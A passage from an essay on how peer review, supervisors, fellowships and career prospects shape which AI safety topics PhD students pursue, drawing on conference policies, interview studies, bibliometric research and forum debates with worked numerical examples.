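| Noisy | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Random | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

These chances are invented, but the pattern is general. As review gets noisier, *b* and *s* move closer together, and the number of submissions matters more than their content. Resubmission increases the advantage of the small papers. In the noisy case, with up to three attempts at each paper and no improvement between them, the substantial paper is accepted 88% of the time, while the three small ones yield about 1.5 acceptances on average.

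Organisers have begun to resist this strategy. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues announced in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that authors must cite and discuss their own related submissions, and that ICML may reject all of an author's papers for breaking the rule. For its 2027 conference, ICLR capped submissions at 20 per author, and at one for groups of authors with nobody qualified to review. Neither cap matters much to a student who writes three papers a year with an established supervisor. The 2026 figures suggest that submitting more papers has limited benefits, since many of the few authors with more than 20 submissions had acceptance rates well below average.

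### When AI writes papers and reviews

AI has made small papers easier to produce. ICLR complains of "paper-shaped objects" from authors who can't verify their main claims. The organisers of the 2026 conference found many submissions that cited nonexistent works, and rejected those papers once at least three people had checked the references. They also ran two AI-text detectors on all 76,139 reviews and told area chairs which reviews both had marked as entirely AI-written.

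Liu and colleagues built their model of authors and reviewers to study what happens when AI enters both jobs. Authors in it weigh the chance of acceptance against the cost of doing the research, and work aimed at acceptance pays better than exploratory work when

*α* + *βy* > 0,

where *y* is the share of reviews that rely on quick, surface signs of quality. The number *α* is the advantage of acceptance-oriented work when every review is careful, and it is negative if careful reviewers favour exploration strongly enough. *β* is how much that advantage grows as *y* goes from 0 to 1. The two kinds of work pay equally when *y* = −*α*/*β*.

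A made-up example shows how AI could move this threshold. An acceptance is worth 10 units, and the effort, measured in the same units, is 3 for exploratory work and 2 for acceptance-oriented work. Careful reviewers accept 40% of exploratory papers and 20% of the others, while quick reviewers do the reverse. When all reviews are careful, exploration earns a net 1 (0.4 × 10 − 3) and acceptance-oriented work earns 0, so *α* is −1. When all are quick, exploration earns −1 and acceptance-oriented work earns 2, an advantage of 3, so *β* is 4. Authors then abandon exploration once quick reviews exceed 25%. If AI reduces the effort of acceptance-oriented work from 2 to 1.5, the threshold falls to 12.5%. If AI reduces it to 1, exploration has no advantage even when every reviewer is careful.

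If AI reduced the effort exploratory work takes by the same amount, the threshold would stay at 25%. The effect on safety research therefore depends on which projects AI speeds up most. AI probably helps more with developing another variation on a known attack than with working out what to test, though that may change as the systems improve.

Because quick reviewing and work aimed at getting accepted reinforce each other, a few careful reviewers may achieve little on their own. Liu and colleagues find that checks on reviewing and rewards for careful reviewers can reverse this cycle. Even temporary measures can have a lasting effect if they move the community far enough towards careful review.

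### Which safety projects fit

The conferences' reports on their review processes don't break down acceptances by kind of safety work, so anyone who wants to know which kinds the conferences favour has to infer it from the rules, the review forms and the cost of the research.

Benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks with a scoring method, suit machine learning conferences very well. NeurIPS has a separate track for evaluations and datasets, and a student can build a benchmark by running existing models without training any. Reviewers can check the tasks and scoring more easily than they can check whether a model with a good score is less likely to cause harm in use, so a student may earn as much credit for a misleading safety benchmark as for an informative one.

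Attacks and defences also suit the timetable. Students can easily report how often an attack makes a model misbehave, and each newly released model gives them a new target. A defence is harder to assess, because it should withstand an attacker who knows how it works and adapts to it. A student short of time before a deadline may test it only against older attacks. Reviewers can ask for more tests, but five days is little time for a student to seriously try to break their own method.

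Interpretability research on small models is affordable, and there are always more components to explain. Reviewers can judge whether changing a component alters the model's behaviour as predicted, but seldom whether the same explanation would hold in a frontier model. AI tools may be making this area harder for honest newcomers. ICLR, which thinks AI systems have poor taste in research questions, refers to a complaint by the chairs of COLM, another conference, about "slopterpretability" papers. Reviewers who have read many such papers may be less patient with a genuine first attempt.

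NeurIPS invites careful evaluations of existing systems and explicitly encourages in-depth analysis of the limitations of existing methods. The main difficulty is time, since a company may replace the model during the 20 weeks between submission and decision. A student can keep the paper relevant for longer by presenting it as a new way of evaluating models, with the current model as an example. But if the most useful finding was that this particular model has a dangerous weakness, the student has spent months making the work more general than the model's users needed.

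Replications and negative results have traditionally fared badly because they seem to offer little new. In 2026, NeurIPS let authors label a paper "Negative Results" if its main contribution is understanding a negative result, but warned that the bar would be high. A student who finds that a published safeguard fails can use the label, but will probably have to explain why it fails. Successful replications have no label of their own, even though a developer who relies on a method for detecting deception would benefit from knowing that other researchers also got it to work.

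Conceptual work without proofs or experiments is a poor fit for machine learning conferences. NeurIPS introduced a "Concept & Feasibility" label for risky, potentially rewarding ideas, but these papers need preliminary results. A student who wants to argue that researchers have misunderstood what it means for a model to deceive may have none. In its handbook, NeurIPS acknowledges a wider problem, telling area chairs that unfashionable subjects "should be treated fairly but often aren't" and asking them to counter this bias.

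Summaries of existing research also fit poorly at machine learning conferences. None of the five contribution types at NeurIPS is meant for them. Authors can submit them as "General", but reviewers still rate originality. A reliable account of which safety methods have been tried, and how they failed, could save other students months, but its author would need to find a novel claim in it or publish it elsewhere.

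### Testimony from AI for social impact

The nearest direct testimony on PhD students comes from a related field, AI for social impact, where researchers work with nonprofits, hospitals and government agencies to build tools for communities with few resources. For *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research*, Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 26 of these researchers between March and August 2025 about why projects fail to reach real use.

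The team emailed corresponding authors whose papers had appeared in the previous five years at venues devoted to such work, then contacted co-authors who had also published there. The interviews, held on Zoom, averaged about 43 minutes. Two team members independently labelled the topics in the transcripts, compared their labels and grouped them into themes, one of which was misaligned incentives in academia.

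One participant said that a PhD student's peers can publish about three papers a year, while a student on a social impact project may spend months on engineering "with no clear roadmap to getting a paper". The participant called this "a true blocking factor for a PhD student".

Another participant kept their topic but changed the kind of paper they wrote. Early in their career, they had no venue for field work, so they wrote methods papers that included it as an application. They spent a lot of effort on methodological improvements that "really were not that useful". One of the study's own authors had added trivial mathematical theorems to satisfy traditionally minded reviewers. In both cases, the additions took time away from the research, a loss that a comparison of students' topics would not show.

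The passages on publication pressure include quotes from four of the 26 participants but no count of how many others agreed. Everyone in the sample had published in the field, so it leaves out students who avoided such work or gave up before publishing, which could make the pressure look weaker than it is. But the interviewers asked about failed projects, and researchers may prefer to blame incentives for a failure rather than their own decisions.

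The comparison with AI safety is closest for projects that need a lot of engineering, such as a system that a company or public agency could use to monitor AI agents. It is weaker for experiments on open-weight models, because a safety student can run them without waiting for a hospital to install anything, and can publish about as quickly as other machine learning students.

### The dispute over rigour

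*The role of academia in AI Safety*, an Effective Altruism Forum post from about 2022, calls for more peer-reviewed papers because writing them forces people to produce concrete solutions to concrete problems. A commenter, Simon, objected that the need to publish pushes researchers towards what they can do with current systems and away from "more uncertain longer-term work". He also thought it led them to pick subproblems they could solve quickly instead of trying to understand the core difficulties. Another commenter, Lukas, warned that a watered-down problem could mislead people into thinking alignment is easy. The post's author replied that some of this would happen, but that the result would still be better than a field that could barely measure its progress.

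Some academics who work on safety argue that when people call an idea unpublishable, they usually haven't explained or justified it well enough for outsiders. Doing so takes effort, but it is also how researchers find out whether the idea works, and it lets others in machine learning build on it. These academics can still grant that computer science undervalues speculative research and overvalues new algorithms at the expense of careful evaluation.

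Value learning, in which an AI system infers what people want, supports the defenders' case. The forum post describes the work on it at Russell's centre as well suited to universities. Value learning addresses a long-term problem, but researchers can divide it into mathematical and experimental questions that reviewers know how to judge. A student can publish on one of these questions without giving up the larger aim.

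Mechanistic interpretability provides evidence for both sides. In the same discussion, Steven, a commenter, pointed out that much of the progress had come from Chris Olah and his collaborators at OpenAI and Anthropic, although the problem was well defined enough for academics to work on. The post's author replied that academics had produced other important interpretability methods, including the widely used SHAP and LIME. Since then, mechanistic interpretability has gained its own workshops at ICML and NeurIPS. An agenda that developed largely outside universities can therefore become publishable, but a student who started on it before reviewers understood it would have taken a larger career risk than one who joined later.

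The social impact interviews are evidence against the claim that unpublishable work is usually badly argued. The participant who disguised field work as an application had evidence from real use. The extra methods made the paper more acceptable but did not make the work more useful, and the trivial theorems were rigorous.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating acceptance as a single judgement. ICLR describes review as judging both correctness and significance, and calls significance "entirely subjective". More rigour can persuade reviewers that a result is correct, but it does much less to persuade them that the result matters. The defenders' advice is therefore most useful for experimental safety work on problems that reviewers already recognise. Simon's complaint is more convincing for research that tries to establish which problems matter.

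Evidence for his side is also hard to gather. Researchers in a field that insists on rigour can point to its published successes, but nobody can count the ideas that students dropped because they couldn't yet make them rigorous, or say how many of those ideas were bad.

Some circumstances have changed since about 2022. Simon expected advanced AI to be quite different from the machine learning systems of the time, which made work on those systems look like a detour. In 2026, the most capable systems are still descendants of the language models of that period, so studying current models is a more direct way to learn about the systems that worry people. Someone who expects another fundamental change in AI could still agree with him. Safety has also become more respectable, and ICML had invited speakers on AI safety and ethics in 2026. Students with safety papers now probably face less suspicion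 of their subject, though their reviewers are also much busier.

### Other places to publish

A student can post a preprint, a public version of a paper, before peer review. NeurIPS accepts papers already posted as preprints. For its 2026 conference, it expected authors to know about work that had appeared by 1 March, whether or not it had passed peer review. Preprints therefore establish who had an idea first, and they let a developer act on a safety finding months before a conference decides on the paper. They don't help a student meet degree requirements if the department counts only peer-reviewed papers.

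Workshops, small meetings attached to the main conferences, let researchers get early feedback on unfinished work. ICML reports that its 2026 conference had 44 of them. Many workshops don't formally publish the papers they accept, and NeurIPS lets authors submit the same work to its main track later. A student can present a risky idea at a safety workshop, hear from specialists, and then decide whether to spend another year on it.

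A journal may suit replications and careful evaluations better than a conference. Reviewers for *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) judge whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. They don't require novelty or a large impact. TMLR accepts submissions throughout the year, so a student can finish an experiment without rushing for a deadline.

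TMLR papers can now also get some of the visibility of conference papers. NeurIPS (2026) selected 88 journal papers for presentation that December, 64 of them from TMLR. They include *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores AI developers on how much they disclose about their models, and a study of methods for finding circuits inside models. The index had been available as a preprint since October 2023. Presentation at NeurIPS may help its authors' reputations, but most interested readers already knew of the work by then.

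FAccT (2026), a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, received 985 submissions and introduced a revise-and-resubmit process. This lets authors improve a promising but flawed paper there instead of starting again with new reviewers elsewhere. FAccT also published the interview study by Majumdar and colleagues, which contains no new algorithm. It may be a better fit than the three largest conferences for safety research on how institutions use AI.

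Some conferences now have position-paper tracks for conceptual arguments, where authors defend a view about what the field should do. ICML had one in 2026. NeurIPS (2025) received nearly 700 submissions to its first such track and gave 496 full consideration. According to an unofficial summary by a forum user called root, 40 were accepted, or about 8% of those considered, compared with 25% in the main track. The submissions may have been weaker on average, but a student whose best idea is an argument can't assume that this track is easier to get into.

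## How supervisors and funders shape a student's topic

Supervisors influence a project much earlier than reviewers, who see it only when the student has finished it. In some programmes, supervisors choose the topic before the student arrives.

### From admission to the reference letter

Professors tend to admit applicants whose interests are close to their own, because they know how to advise such students, whose work adds to what the group has already done. This suits applicants too if they describe their interests honestly. But an applicant who cares most about an unusual safety problem may write about a more familiar one to get in, and then feel obliged to work on it.

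If a professor's grant pays for a student's place, it may determine the topic, because the professor needs results to show the funder. The grant constrains only students who would have chosen a different project, and the constraint often comes from the professor's own incentives. According to *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, academics compete for grants by working on topics that a committee considers worth funding, so many of them crowd into fashionable areas. A survey that asked students only about their own motives would miss the influence of their professors' incentives.

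Once the student has started, the supervisor's main influence is advice. Adam Gleave, a researcher who thinks more people in AI safety should do a PhD, points out that testing an idea can easily take six months, while an experienced mentor can often tell at once how promising it is. Steering students away from dead ends also benefits the supervisor, since dead ends rarely produce papers. A supervisor may turn down an idea because it is flawed, because it would be hard to publish, or because they know too little about the subject to supervise it. Only turning down a flawed idea is sure to help the student do more for safety, and the student may not be able to tell why an idea was rejected.

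In AI research at leading American universities, supervisors are normally co-authors on most or all of their students' papers, even if they contributed little. Both therefore benefit when the student publishes. Their interests can diverge once the student has enough papers to graduate and can risk an ambitious project that is unlikely to succeed, because another paper always helps the supervisor with the next grant.

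On the other hand, a supervisor with several students can take more risk than any one of them. If seven students each tried a project like B from the earlier example, with an independent 20% chance of a paper, the supervisor would have a 79% chance of at least one paper (1 − 0.8⁷), though each student would still have only a 20% chance. A supervisor who mainly wants one famous result might therefore push students towards more ambitious work than they would choose for themselves.

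Students who want to become professors also need a good reference. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) says that hiring committees give substantial weight to mentors' letters. Supervisors look good when their students get good jobs, so they usually have reason to write a strong letter. But they can't say much about work they don't understand, which gives students some incentive to stay close to their supervisor's subject. Selection panels also consider whether a candidate has become independent of their supervisor. *Measuring researcher independence using bibliometric data* proposes an indicator for this and tries it out on four researchers and their supervisors. A student may therefore need to stay close enough to the supervisor's subject to get a detailed letter while doing enough separate work to look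 independent.

### How closely students follow their supervisors

Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The independence paradox in scientific careers*, traced the topics of students and mentors in chemistry, neuroscience and physics between 1960 and 2021. They had records of about half a million mentoring relationships among 80,000 scientists, each with at least 20 papers. For each pair, they built a network of all the papers that either person had written, and linked two papers if some other paper cited both. They treated each dense cluster of at least ten papers as a topic. The student's independence is

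*R* = (topics on which only the student published) / (all the student's topics).

A student who shares two topics with the mentor and has two separate ones has an *R* of 1/2. Among scientists who began publishing before 1990, whose careers the team could follow for over 30 years, very few worked only on new topics (*R* = 1). This group was the smallest in all three fields, smaller than the group that stayed entirely within the mentor's topics.

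This measure probably exaggerates how much students inherit from their mentors, because it counts a topic as the mentor's if the mentor has published on it at all. If a student brings a new problem into the group and the mentor co-authors the papers, the measure counts the topic as inherited even though the student introduced it.

Xing and colleagues then looked at how topic choice relates to citations. They measured the distance between a student and a mentor, *L*, as the average number of links on the shortest path between their papers. Students' citations first rose with distance and then fell. In the regression, distance contributes

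*b*₁*L* + *b*₂*L*²,

with *b*₁ positive and *b*₂ negative, so citations peak at *L* = −*b*₁/(2*b*₂). The most cited students worked moderately far from their mentors, often on subjects that were a sideline for the mentor. In chemistry, about 37% of students earned more citation credit than their mentor in the mentor's secondary topics but less in the main ones. Only 1% did the reverse.

Distance from a supervisor's topics can explain only a modest part of the variation in citations, since the whole model, which also includes the student's productivity and the mentor's citations, accounts for 16% to 20% of it. The model also leaves out people who tried to become independent early and then left research, so it may understate the risk of moving away from a supervisor's topics.

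The closest evidence for AI concerns co-authorship. In *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?*, Rosenfeld and Maksimov (2022) started with about 14,000 pairs of computer scientists and their supervisors. They sorted the 3,401 graduates with at least five active years after the PhD by how quickly they stopped writing papers with their supervisors.

| | Stopped almost at once | Stopped over about five years | Continued |
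|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 1,950 | 1,155 | 296 |
| Papers during the PhD | 4.08 | 3.45 | 3.95 |
| Share of those papers written with the supervisor | 49% | 61% | 69% |
| Average citations five years after graduation | 2,311 | 1,924 | 1,622 |

Rosenfeld and Maksimov's evidence is too weak to support their advice that young computer scientists should stop collaborating with their supervisors as soon as possible. Graduates who stopped almost at once had 42% more citations than those who continued, but the groups already differed during the PhD. Researchers who write many papers with other people will have a smaller share with their supervisor and more citations, even if working with the supervisor does no harm. Graduates can also stop writing papers with their supervisor but continue to work on the supervisor's topic.

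At least in biomedicine, students who stay close to their supervisor's research are more likely to win funding early in their careers. Ding, Liu and colleagues, in *Advisor–Advisee Research Overlap and Its Implications for Scientists’ Early-Career Performance*, followed 11,289 new American faculty members for their first ten years of running a laboratory. Those whose research overlapped more with their supervisor's were more likely to win R01 grants, the National Institutes of Health's standard large awards for individual projects, and published more papers. Ding and colleagues think the main reason is tacit knowledge, the skills people pick up by working beside an expert. They found no sign that overlap made the new professors' early papers less disruptive.

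In an earlier version with a larger sample, Ding and colleagues found that the benefit of overlap shrank as the supervisor's status rose, including after the supervisor won a major award. A famous supervisor's topic may therefore be less rewarding to inherit. In computer science, however, graduates who kept writing papers with their supervisors had slightly more successful supervisors than graduates who did not.

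Liénard and colleagues studied an earlier career step, getting a permanent research position. They compared the abstracts of 18,856 biomedical researchers with those of their PhD and postdoctoral supervisors, leaving out joint papers. They counted researchers as successful if they later trained a student or postdoc, which 60% never did. Successful researchers' abstracts were more similar to those of both supervisors than other researchers' abstracts were. In a model that combined all the factors, similarity to the postdoctoral supervisor improved predictions of success, but similarity to the PhD supervisor did not. Researchers also did better if their two supervisors had different expertise, so a student who learns one specialism during the PhD and another afterwards may have an advantage.

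The findings are compatible if a supervisor's topic helps a young scientist get established but limits what they can achieve over a whole career. However, they come from different fields and are based on different measures of success. If AI safety follows the biomedical pattern, a new graduate who wants funding has reason to stay close to the supervisor's topic even when a less related safety problem is more valuable. This incentive may be weaker in machine learning, where students can learn many techniques from published code.

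### Influence or matching

Students choose supervisors whose work they like, so similar topics don't show that the supervisor changed anyone's mind. Let *m* be the share of a supervisor's students who already preferred the supervisor's topic when they applied, and let *c* be the share of the others who switch to it. If nobody moves in the other direction, the share who end up on the supervisor's topic is

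*m* + (1 − *m*)*c*.

Suppose that 80% of students work on their supervisor's topic. All of them may have wanted to before they joined, in which case the supervisor had no influence. Or only 50% of students may have wanted to, and the supervisor converted 60% of the rest. Publications alone can't distinguish the two cases. Application essays would help, because they record what students said they wanted beforehand, although applicants tailor them to the professors they hope to join.

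*Social Influence Given (Partially) Deliberate Matching* (Liu, Stuart and Azoulay, 2017) suggests another way to separate influence from matching. People choose each other for a few qualities but are then exposed to many others they hadn't considered. If they become more alike in those other qualities, matching is a less likely explanation. For example, a student might choose a supervisor for their expertise in interpretability without considering that the supervisor also likes building benchmarks. If the student later starts building benchmarks too, that is better evidence of influence than the fact that both work on interpretability.

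The strongest causal evidence comes from the seventeenth century. *Teacher-directed scientific change* (2025) covers all 111,242 students at Oxford and Cambridge between 1600 and 1720 and measures their research direction from the text of their publications. The results indicate that exposure to different teachers shaped what students later worked on. Because students choose their teachers, the paper uses three methods to isolate the teachers' influence. The first predicts a student's college from their home region, the second examines what happened when teachers left a college, and the third uses the expulsion of teachers after the English Civil War, which was unrelated to individual students' interests.

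A college tutor in 1650 probably had more influence on students than a supervisor has today, because modern students can read new research from anywhere on the day it appears. The study still shows that students choosing supervisors who share their interests need not fully explain why their topics are similar. Researchers could run a similar test in AI by following students whose supervisors left for companies partway through the degree, but they would have to account for the loss of funding and equipment as well as advice.

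### Two accounts of supervision

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* describes its author's decision to leave a German programme. The author had joined intending to reconsider later, and by then was unhappy and unproductive and no longer believed the work would have an impact. The essay advises applicants to find out whether a grant has already fixed the project and whether the supervisor is likely to reject most of their ideas. It presents these as risks to check for, so it does not show how many German students face them.

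Gleave had a much better experience, because his supervisor wanted high-quality research and not only publications, and he had almost complete control over how he spent his time. He thinks a student with a hands-off supervisor and three to five years of funding can try at least two ambitious, risky agendas. But he says many people waste the opportunity on safe, incremental work. If he is right, supervisors are only part of the problem, because many students choose cautious projects even when nobody makes them.

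Gleave also grants that a PhD does very little to teach students to judge whether a result matters for safety, unless people around them care about the question. A student with complete freedom can therefore still choose a topic badly. To make up for this, Gleave suggests attending safety workshops or interning with a safety team. The German essay similarly warns against universities with no AI safety researchers or AI companies nearby.

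The two writers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both say that students develop good judgement by trying out their own ideas, and both tell applicants to question a professor's current students before accepting an offer. They disagree mainly about how often a PhD offers this freedom and whether other jobs offer more of it. Two people's experiences can't settle that, particularly when one quit and the other enjoyed the degree. Gleave says he has seen plenty of students with flawed supervisors become good researchers, but he acknowledges that universities may have admitted people who would have done well anywhere.

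How much a fixed project limits a student also depends on when in the PhD it comes. Gleave advises students to begin with other people's ideas, even ones unrelated to safety, and to move to their own after a year or two. A grant that dictates only the student's first project would fit that plan, but one that dictates projects for the whole degree would not.

David Krueger, the alignment professor now at Montreal, gave his students more freedom than most supervisors do when he ran a group at Cambridge. He had no alignment agenda for his seven PhD students to carry out and tried to help them pursue their own research. He had looked for talented people who already understood machine learning and cared about the risks. In the formula above, he aimed for a high *m* for safety as a whole, so he had less need to influence his students later.

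This approach may have a drawback, because a supervisor whose students all work on different problems can't be an expert in each of them. Xing and colleagues found that students tended to have less long-term impact if their mentors worked on many topics. The approach also depends on finding enough applicants who already care about safety. The German essay points out that a safety-minded student may take a PhD place from someone with no interest in the subject, whereas a safety organisation that didn't hire that student would have hired another safety researcher. By that reasoning, a student adds most in a group where nobody else works on safety, which is also where the supervisor is most likely to steer them towards another topic.

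### Money that follows the student

Students with their own funding can choose a supervisor without worrying about which grants the professor holds. *Technical PhD Fellowships* describes one source, the Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute pays a fellow's tuition and fees for five years, plus a stipend of $40,000 a year in the United States, Britain or Canada, and provides $10,000 for expenses such as travel and computing. Professors can take on a fellow at little cost, so they have less reason to insist on a particular project. But the fellow still needs the professor's advice and, for an academic job, a reference.

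FLI requires its fellows to work on existential safety, which it defines as preventing catastrophes that would permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential. Preventing collisions between self-driving cars doesn't count unless it belongs to a coherent plan for reducing existential risk. The definition includes arguing that researchers have chosen the wrong technical problems, but machine learning conferences rarely reward this kind of conceptual work. A fellow could get funding for such an argument but would still need to find somewhere to publish it.

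FLI also tries to influence where fellows work next. Fellows must donate half their gross pay to charity if, within two years of the fellowship, they join a company that is racing to build AI with human-level or greater abilities and isn't pushing for strong binding regulation. FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as examples. The rule reduces the reward for choosing a topic that would impress those companies. It probably also deters applicants who want to work on safety inside one, so differences between fellows and other students would partly reflect who applied.

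It is hard to say how much the fellowship has changed what anyone studies. FLI lists 15 recipients, including eight in the class of 2022 and two in the class of 2025, and credits its fellows with a "deep and lasting impact". The papers it lists include work on bypassing language models' safeguards and a survey of problems with training models on human feedback. Most come from the laboratory that a former fellow, Zhijing Jin, now runs at the University of Toronto. Some of the lab's papers, such as a study of political bias in language models, seem only loosely related to existential safety, though they may be part of a larger plan.

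A list of papers can't show what the fellows would have done without the money. Comparing fellows with shortlisted applicants who narrowly missed out would be a better test of the funding's effect. FLI designed the programme for students who already planned to work on existential safety or lacked the funds to do so, which suggests that it mostly helps students pursue a topic they had already chosen. FLI is not accepting applications in the autumn of 2026 while it reassesses the programme, and has given no date for reopening.

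Company fellowships are shorter and closer to the company's interests. OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot Safety Fellowship that runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. It is open to people from many backgrounds and not specifically for PhD students. Fellows receive a stipend, computing support and mentors from the company. A fellow can therefore spend almost five months on a problem that no grant at their university would cover.

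In return, OpenAI expects fellows to produce something substantial by the end of the programme, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. Its priorities include robustness, the oversight of AI agents and severe misuse. The programme lasts slightly longer than a typical foundation-model project, so it favours work that students can already finish between conference deadlines. Fellows have no access to OpenAI's internal systems, so they cannot study many questions about how the company trains its models. They might also hesitate to publish harsh criticism of a possible future employer, although the announcement does not forbid it.

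Sponsors with no interest in AI safety may interfere less. The Business Times' *Quant firms are racing to fund PhDs, build labs* reports that G-Research, a London trading firm, funds 43 PhD students at eight British universities. A rival, Qube Research & Technologies, sponsors more than 70 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers. Charles Martinez, who leads G-Research's academic outreach, says the firm doesn't expect the students it funds to join it or do work useful in finance. The firm hopes to become better known among potential recruits.

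If G-Research's own description of its funding is accurate, a student it funds could choose a safety topic more freely than one funded by a professor's safety grant. But a firm that funds students to raise its profile has little reason to pick those whose work nobody in its field will notice. The students also get to know an employer outside AI safety, which could affect what they do after the degree even if it never affects the thesis.

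## How the prospect of a professorship or a company job shapes the agenda

Most grants and fellowships end with the degree, so students also have to think about their next job. University departments and AI companies look for different things in a graduate.

### From the PhD to tenure

To become a professor, a graduate applies for a tenure-track post, either straight after the PhD or after a few years as a postdoc. In the United States, the university usually decides on tenure around the sixth year of the post, and a professor who doesn't get it normally has to leave. The path takes about 14 years, counting the median 5.7 years for the PhD, two for a postdoc and six before the tenure decision. Someone who starts a PhD in 2026 could hope for tenure in about 2040.

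Applicants for a professorship send the hiring committee their publication list, a research plan and recommendation letters. The committee then invites a few applicants to give a talk and meet the department. Publication lists probably matter most at the start, when the committee has many applicants and has met none of them. A student with an unusual safety agenda may defend it well in person, but only if the committee invites them.

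According to NCSES, 28% of 2024 American computing PhD graduates with a definite job in the country were going to academic employers, and most of the others were going to industry. The 28% is only a rough guide to how many graduates become professors, because it includes lecturers and research staff who will never be considered for tenure and excludes postdocs, some of whom later get professorships.

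More students aim for a professorship than get one. If 10% of students became professors and one in three of those who tried succeeded, 30% would have spent their PhD preparing to compete for one. Some undecided students will prepare too, because they lose little by trying. One commenter on *AI x-risk reduction*, David Krueger's essay on why he chose a university over a company, says a tenure-track job at a top-20 university is really hard to get. Another replies that people who fail can still become research scientists at companies, since the two paths differ by about two years of postdoctoral work.

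A professorship therefore exerts its full pull only on students who want one, and a weaker pull on those who haven't ruled it out.

Some people want a professorship because they think it would help them improve AI safety. Krueger estimated that a professor could train about ten new researchers in five years, compared with about three for someone at a company. He also thought that a professor could speak more freely about AI policy. If a student shares this reasoning, a paper that helps them get a faculty job has safety value beyond its contents, because they could then train others. Choosing an easily publishable project for that reason would not count as distortion, provided the student estimates that value honestly.

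But the estimate of ten researchers was a quick guess. A commenter who had discussed the question with Krueger expected good research to attract more people to the field than personal mentoring would. Krueger thought a faculty job was clearly the better choice unless advanced AI was less than five to ten years away. He agreed that for someone just starting a PhD, the range would be more like ten to fifteen years.

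### Whether job security changes what people study

A student might plan to do conventional work first and turn to the most important problems after getting tenure. American professors' records suggest that they do more novel and risky research after tenure, though they produce fewer highly cited papers. Their publication rate typically rises sharply on the tenure track and peaks just before tenure. It then usually stays high in laboratory fields such as biology and chemistry but falls substantially in fields such as mathematics and sociology. These changes follow the year of tenure more closely than career age, so aging alone doesn't explain them.

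The drop in highly cited papers may occur because risky projects fail more often, because tenured professors put in less effort, or because unfamiliar work gets fewer citations than it merits. The records also can't show what researchers who didn't get tenure would have studied with a secure job.

Machine learning professors, like biologists, run groups of students who need papers, so their output probably stays high after tenure. But if newly tenured professors turn to riskier projects and take their students with them, the students bear much of the career risk without the protection of tenure.

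*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) studied biomedical scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder that gives long grants, tolerates early failure and lets scientists experiment. Ordinary grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) have shorter review cycles and require scientists to say in advance what they will deliver. Because Howard Hughes picks outstanding people, the study compared them with NIH-funded scientists who had similar achievements. The Howard Hughes scientists went on to produce high-impact papers at a much higher rate, and their research moved into new areas.

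Scientists with similar records can still differ in promise, and the institute's selectors may have noticed differences that don't appear in their records. The institute's support also differs from an ordinary grant in several ways, so it is hard to say how much of the effect comes from tolerance of failure.

PhD students differ from professors and the institute's scientists, who have already shown what they can do and have skills and staff to use when given freedom. A student with a five-year fellowship has similar freedom at first but has to find a job at the end, and an employer may hold a failed project against them even if the funder didn't. On the other hand, students have less invested in an old topic, so security might change their agendas more. A fellowship that guaranteed a few years of research pay after graduation would come closer to testing this.

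Postponing safety work until after tenure also makes it less valuable if AI is advancing quickly. Many more people may be working on safety in a decade, which would make each person's contribution matter less. Some people have guessed that a ten-year delay reduces the value of safety work by a factor of three to ten. At those rates, work that a student postpones for 14 years would have to be about 5 to 25 times as useful as what the student could do now to justify the wait.

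### Safety as a career move

In September 2022, a year after starting his faculty job at Cambridge, Krueger acknowledged that academic incentives draw people towards less relevant topics. But he thought there was a good chance that safety would be mainstream enough within about five years to be a good career move for an academic.

Krueger's five-year period ends in 2027. Students' interest has grown as he hoped, and the large conferences accept safety papers. His move to Montreal shows that at least one other university wanted an alignment professor, though he was already well known by then.

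Student demand for AI safety is a poor guide to faculty hiring. It may even lower each candidate's chances of getting a post, unless the number of safety posts grows as fast as the number of candidates. Krueger's forecast therefore looks right about publishing and recruiting students, but there is much less evidence that working on safety helps a new graduate become a professor. A good test would compare the job offers of graduates with similar publication records inside and outside safety.

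Growth may also favour some kinds of safety work over others. In *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* (2023), a PhD student at the University of Amsterdam predicted that universities' share of the field would grow. One professor there was planning a course that would include the oversight of advanced AI, and four others were at least reading about the risks. Commenters expected the new academics to choose problems such as stopping chatbots from explaining how to make bombs. One commenter couldn't imagine how a student would publish enough for a dissertation on aligning a fully autonomous agent with the interests of all humanity. Another thought that most academic safety work would miss the important problems, but that a tiny fraction might be critical because universities are so large.

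A rise in the career value of some safety topics can reduce distortion for one student and increase it for another. In this example with invented numbers, students choose among three projects and, as in the model of distortion, pick the one with the highest *V* + *w* × *C*.

| Project | Safety value (*V*) | Career value (*C*) before | Career value (*C*) after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary machine learning | 0 | 10 | 10 |
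| Fashionable safety topic | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Unfashionable safety topic | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Before the change, students with *w* below about 0.56 pick the unfashionable topic and the others do ordinary machine learning. Nobody picks the fashionable topic because it offers too little of either kind of value. Once its career value rises to 10, everyone with *w* above 0.33 picks it. This raises the safety value contributed by each student with *w* above 0.56 from 0 to 2 units, but lowers it from 5 to 2 for those with *w* between 0.33 and 0.56, who leave the most useful problem.

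The field loses 3 units for each student who leaves the unfashionable topic and gains 2 for each who leaves ordinary machine learning. It gains overall only if the second group is more than 1.5 times as large as the first. Many early safety students were presumably in the first group, since they entered when safety research did little for a career. Today's much larger intake probably includes more people who would otherwise have done ordinary machine learning.

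So the distortion may well have changed from pulling students out of safety to pulling them towards its popular topics. Donors could counteract this by funding research that universities don't reward, as one commenter on the Amsterdam student's essay recommends. A popular topic can also be the most useful one, in which case its popularity does no harm.

### What a company job rewards

A long publication list may matter less for students who want to join a frontier company. A company can test programming and research skills in interviews, and it needs people who work well in teams. A DeepMind researcher confirmed in 2022 that the company favoured larger group projects than universities do, although its leaders directed few of them. These students have reason to build working systems and to choose problems that a company's safety team would recognise, even when another topic would produce more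 first-author papers.

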